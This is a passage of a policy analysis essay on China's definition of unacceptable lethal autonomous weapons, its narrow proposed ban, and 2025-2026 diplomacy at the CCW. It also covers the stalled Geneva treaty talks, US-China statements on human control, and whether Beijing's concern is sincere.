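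Drone B would kill indiscriminately, like a land mine, and nobody could call it off. Its manufacturer could still avoid the ban by freezing the software at launch, which engineers often do anyway to make software easier to verify.

Lawyers might have trouble classifying even drone C. Whether a drone has learned more than people expected depends on what they expected, so its manufacturer would need to record those expectations before launch. A manufacturer that predicted almost any behavior could then say that nothing the drone learned was unexpected. China acknowledges part of the problem by calling for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

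Drones A and B fall outside the ban, but they don't meet China's description of an acceptable weapon either. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it is always under human control and people can suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the principles of distinction (telling fighters from civilians), proportionality and precaution. At most two of the 16 combinations could meet these conditions, depending on whether China would accept a weapon that learns in unexpected ways. At least 13 are therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Some of these weapons would be strange, but drone B would be fairly easy to build.

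### Is the ban empty?

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is "remarkably narrow". A ban based on it would leave out many autonomous weapons, including some that China is developing. Mako points out that these weapons could still fail to recognize civilians or judge proportionality in complicated surroundings. It would also be harder to determine who was responsible for an unlawful attack if a person was somewhat involved but the software made most of the decisions.

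The criterion that a weapon kill indiscriminately narrows the ban further. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that can't distinguish fighters from civilians, so China's ban would cover only a small subset of weapons that are already illegal. Armies also have a selfish reason to avoid a drone that attacks regardless of the target, since it would attack their own soldiers.

Lethality is a weak criterion too. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that lethality concerns a weapon's use and effects rather than its design. China's version of the criterion depends on the payload, which is easier to inspect, but a charge meant only to wreck a radar antenna can still kill the technician beside it.

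China's approach looks much better if the conditions for acceptable weapons apply to everything outside the ban. Drones A and B would then both be unlawful because they don't distinguish between targets, and drone B also because nobody can suspend it. The ban would cover only the most extreme weapon, and regulation would cover the rest. Acheson reports that the vast majority of states in the 2022 talks also supported banning some systems and regulating others, although they disagreed about which to ban and which to regulate.

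A narrow ban may also be easier to agree on. The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits only lasers intended to blind people permanently, so countries can still develop other laser weapons. Yet it kept a particularly cruel kind of weapon from becoming normal. A ban on drone C might have a similar effect if it persuaded engineers to include a stop function in every design.

This defense depends on how strict the conditions for acceptable weapons are. Mako writes that China requires "appropriate" human involvement in weapons outside the ban. The 2022 paper uses stronger language, referring to weapons that are always under human control and calling for "necessary" interaction between people and machines. But it lets each country choose its own measures, and how to enforce them, according to its national situation. If China decided that setting a search area before launch was enough human control,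 other countries would have no agreed standard for challenging that decision.

Mako concludes that China's position fits human-on-the-loop supervision better than a requirement for a person to approve each target. That seems right, since a person can have the power to suspend an attack at any time without having to approve anything. But this veto is of little use if the operator has no time to exercise it, as in the example of 96 simultaneous attacks.

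### From the 2025 papers to the March 2026 statement

China's later statements add detail but don't change the test for an unacceptable weapon. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), submitted to the UN that April, proposes a system of testing and assessment based on levels of AI risk. This proposal comes closest to engineering. Under such a system, a country might require more recall trials for an armed swarm than for a scouting drone. The ministry doesn't define the levels or say what a weapon would have to achieve at each one.

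In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature." It wanted countries to agree first on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and on what the rules should cover. On 6 November, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for countries to complete the elements of a possible agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

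That same month, China issued a white paper on arms control and submitted its *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, to the CCW. In the working paper, China calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for discussing these weapons, stresses consensus, and seeks a balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate military needs. The choice of forum matters because the CCW includes the major military powers but gives each a veto.

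In March 2026, defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to "technological runaway" (技术失控) and even make the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* a reality (Ministry of National Defense, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*). 失控 has several meanings, but the reference to the film leaves little doubt that Jiang meant machines that rebel. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported the warning in English but left out the film reference.

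The ministry's Chinese and English texts also differ on a point of policy. In both, Jiang says people must have the leading role in military AI. Only the English text adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Foreign readers therefore received a firmer commitment than Chinese readers did. The addition closely resembles the wording of the 2021 position paper, so a translator may have inserted a familiar phrase.

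### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, ending three years of work, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether the instrument would be binding. Countries then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference that could have started formal treaty negotiations.

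*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, most countries supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate." At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, a weaker text still mentioned negotiations, prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

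ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the final decision was to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. The agreement may have no legal force, and any country can still block it.

China was not the main obstacle in the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting, lists China among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. This fits China's promise to negotiate when conditions are mature, and may mean that it thinks they are now closer to that point. But because Russia stopped the negotiations, China never had to say whether it would accept a ban on weapons that have only some of the five traits in its definition.

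### What Beijing and Washington have agreed on

The clearest agreement between China and the United States concerns nuclear weapons. At their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Their statement was political, with no inspections or technical requirements, and it covers far fewer weapons than China's position at the CCW.

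The leaders' statement also leaves out much of what Chinese analysts fear. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a 2026 policy brief, Yuan identifies three factors that could affect whether AI leads to nuclear use: the degree of human control, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI shifts the balance between attack and defense. The statement addresses only human control, so a president could make the final decision and still act on a false warning from software.

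Chinese analysts are also concerned that American AI could locate China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea. If the United States could destroy enough of them in a first strike, China might be unable to retaliate. A person could approve every step of such an attack, so a rule on human control would not prevent it. China addresses this fear more directly when it calls on countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI.

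Talks continued at several levels in 2026. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported that Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua University that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He suggested that China and the United States discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said the two countries should lead in writing the rules.

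Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese view of how the two governments could agree on acceptable uses. Bot Mutiny reports that in November the United States said Xi and Donald Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference. It mentions no agreement, and the United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

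### Few signs of influence on engineers

The Chinese works known to cite the UN papers are about policy and vocabulary. CISS quotes the 2022 paper in its glossary. In January 2023, it published *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治*, a study in which Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su mention the 2021 paper's demands for accountability and trained operators. Zhu works in strategic planning at Qiyuan Laboratory, but the study has no technical content.

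No known technical paper or standard cites either UN paper as the source of its requirements, but nobody has published a systematic search, so examples may exist. The engineers at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Beihang give other reasons for their work, chiefly surviving combat and preventing crashes.

The standards' content is more informative than their references. By late 2025, China had been telling other countries for nearly four years that people must be able to suspend weapons at any time. Yet CICC's standard for testing groups of unmanned systems, an obvious place to apply that policy, doesn't require testing whether an operator can stop the whole group. CICC is not a government department, so this is only weak evidence about the PLA's own rules.

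Chinese diplomats and engineers match more closely on the purpose of autonomy. China told the CCW that autonomy is mainly meant to reduce dependence on "human and external resources" and help weapons survive. A year later, Pan and colleagues defined a self-protecting drone in almost the same terms, and their formula penalized help from people. The similarity probably comes from a shared technical vocabulary. This case shows that a government can ask for both human control and less human involvement in the same document, and that engineers may find the second easier to measure.

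### Sincere concern or diplomatic positioning

Several facts suggest that the concern is sincere. China has defined unacceptable weapons by the same five traits since 2018, and since at least 2021 it has asked that humans be able to suspend autonomous weapons. Chinese defense experts raise similar fears of escalation in articles written for one another, where there is less to gain from impressing foreign diplomats. The Party also insists on controlling all use of force, which gives it a reason of its own to want weapons that stay under control.

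Zhu and colleagues likewise warn that competition could lead great powers to deploy unstable systems too early and give machines more authority to fire.

The argument that China's proposed ban is diplomatic positioning starts with how little China would give up under it. According to *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila, Beijing wants to present itself as a responsible international player. The March 2026 statement served this purpose and also criticized the American military. Insisting on agreed definitions first also lets China support a treaty in principle while the PLA continues to develop autonomous weapons.

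Zhu and colleagues' own research, based on 21 interviews with delegates and observation of the Geneva talks, offers some support for this reading. They found that countries with strong defense research tend to prefer loose, voluntary rules, while those with weaker research want a binding ban because they expect to fall further behind. They compared an American-led group with a group of 13 developing countries, but China has the same incentive as the Americans to protect its programs.

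The two readings are compatible, because a government can fear weapons it can't stop and still want to keep every weapon it thinks it can stop. The ban on drone C doesn't distinguish these motives, since China would give up nothing by accepting it. A better test would be a binding rule that drones must not fire whenever people can no longer suspend them, because it would rule out attacks after the link has failed.
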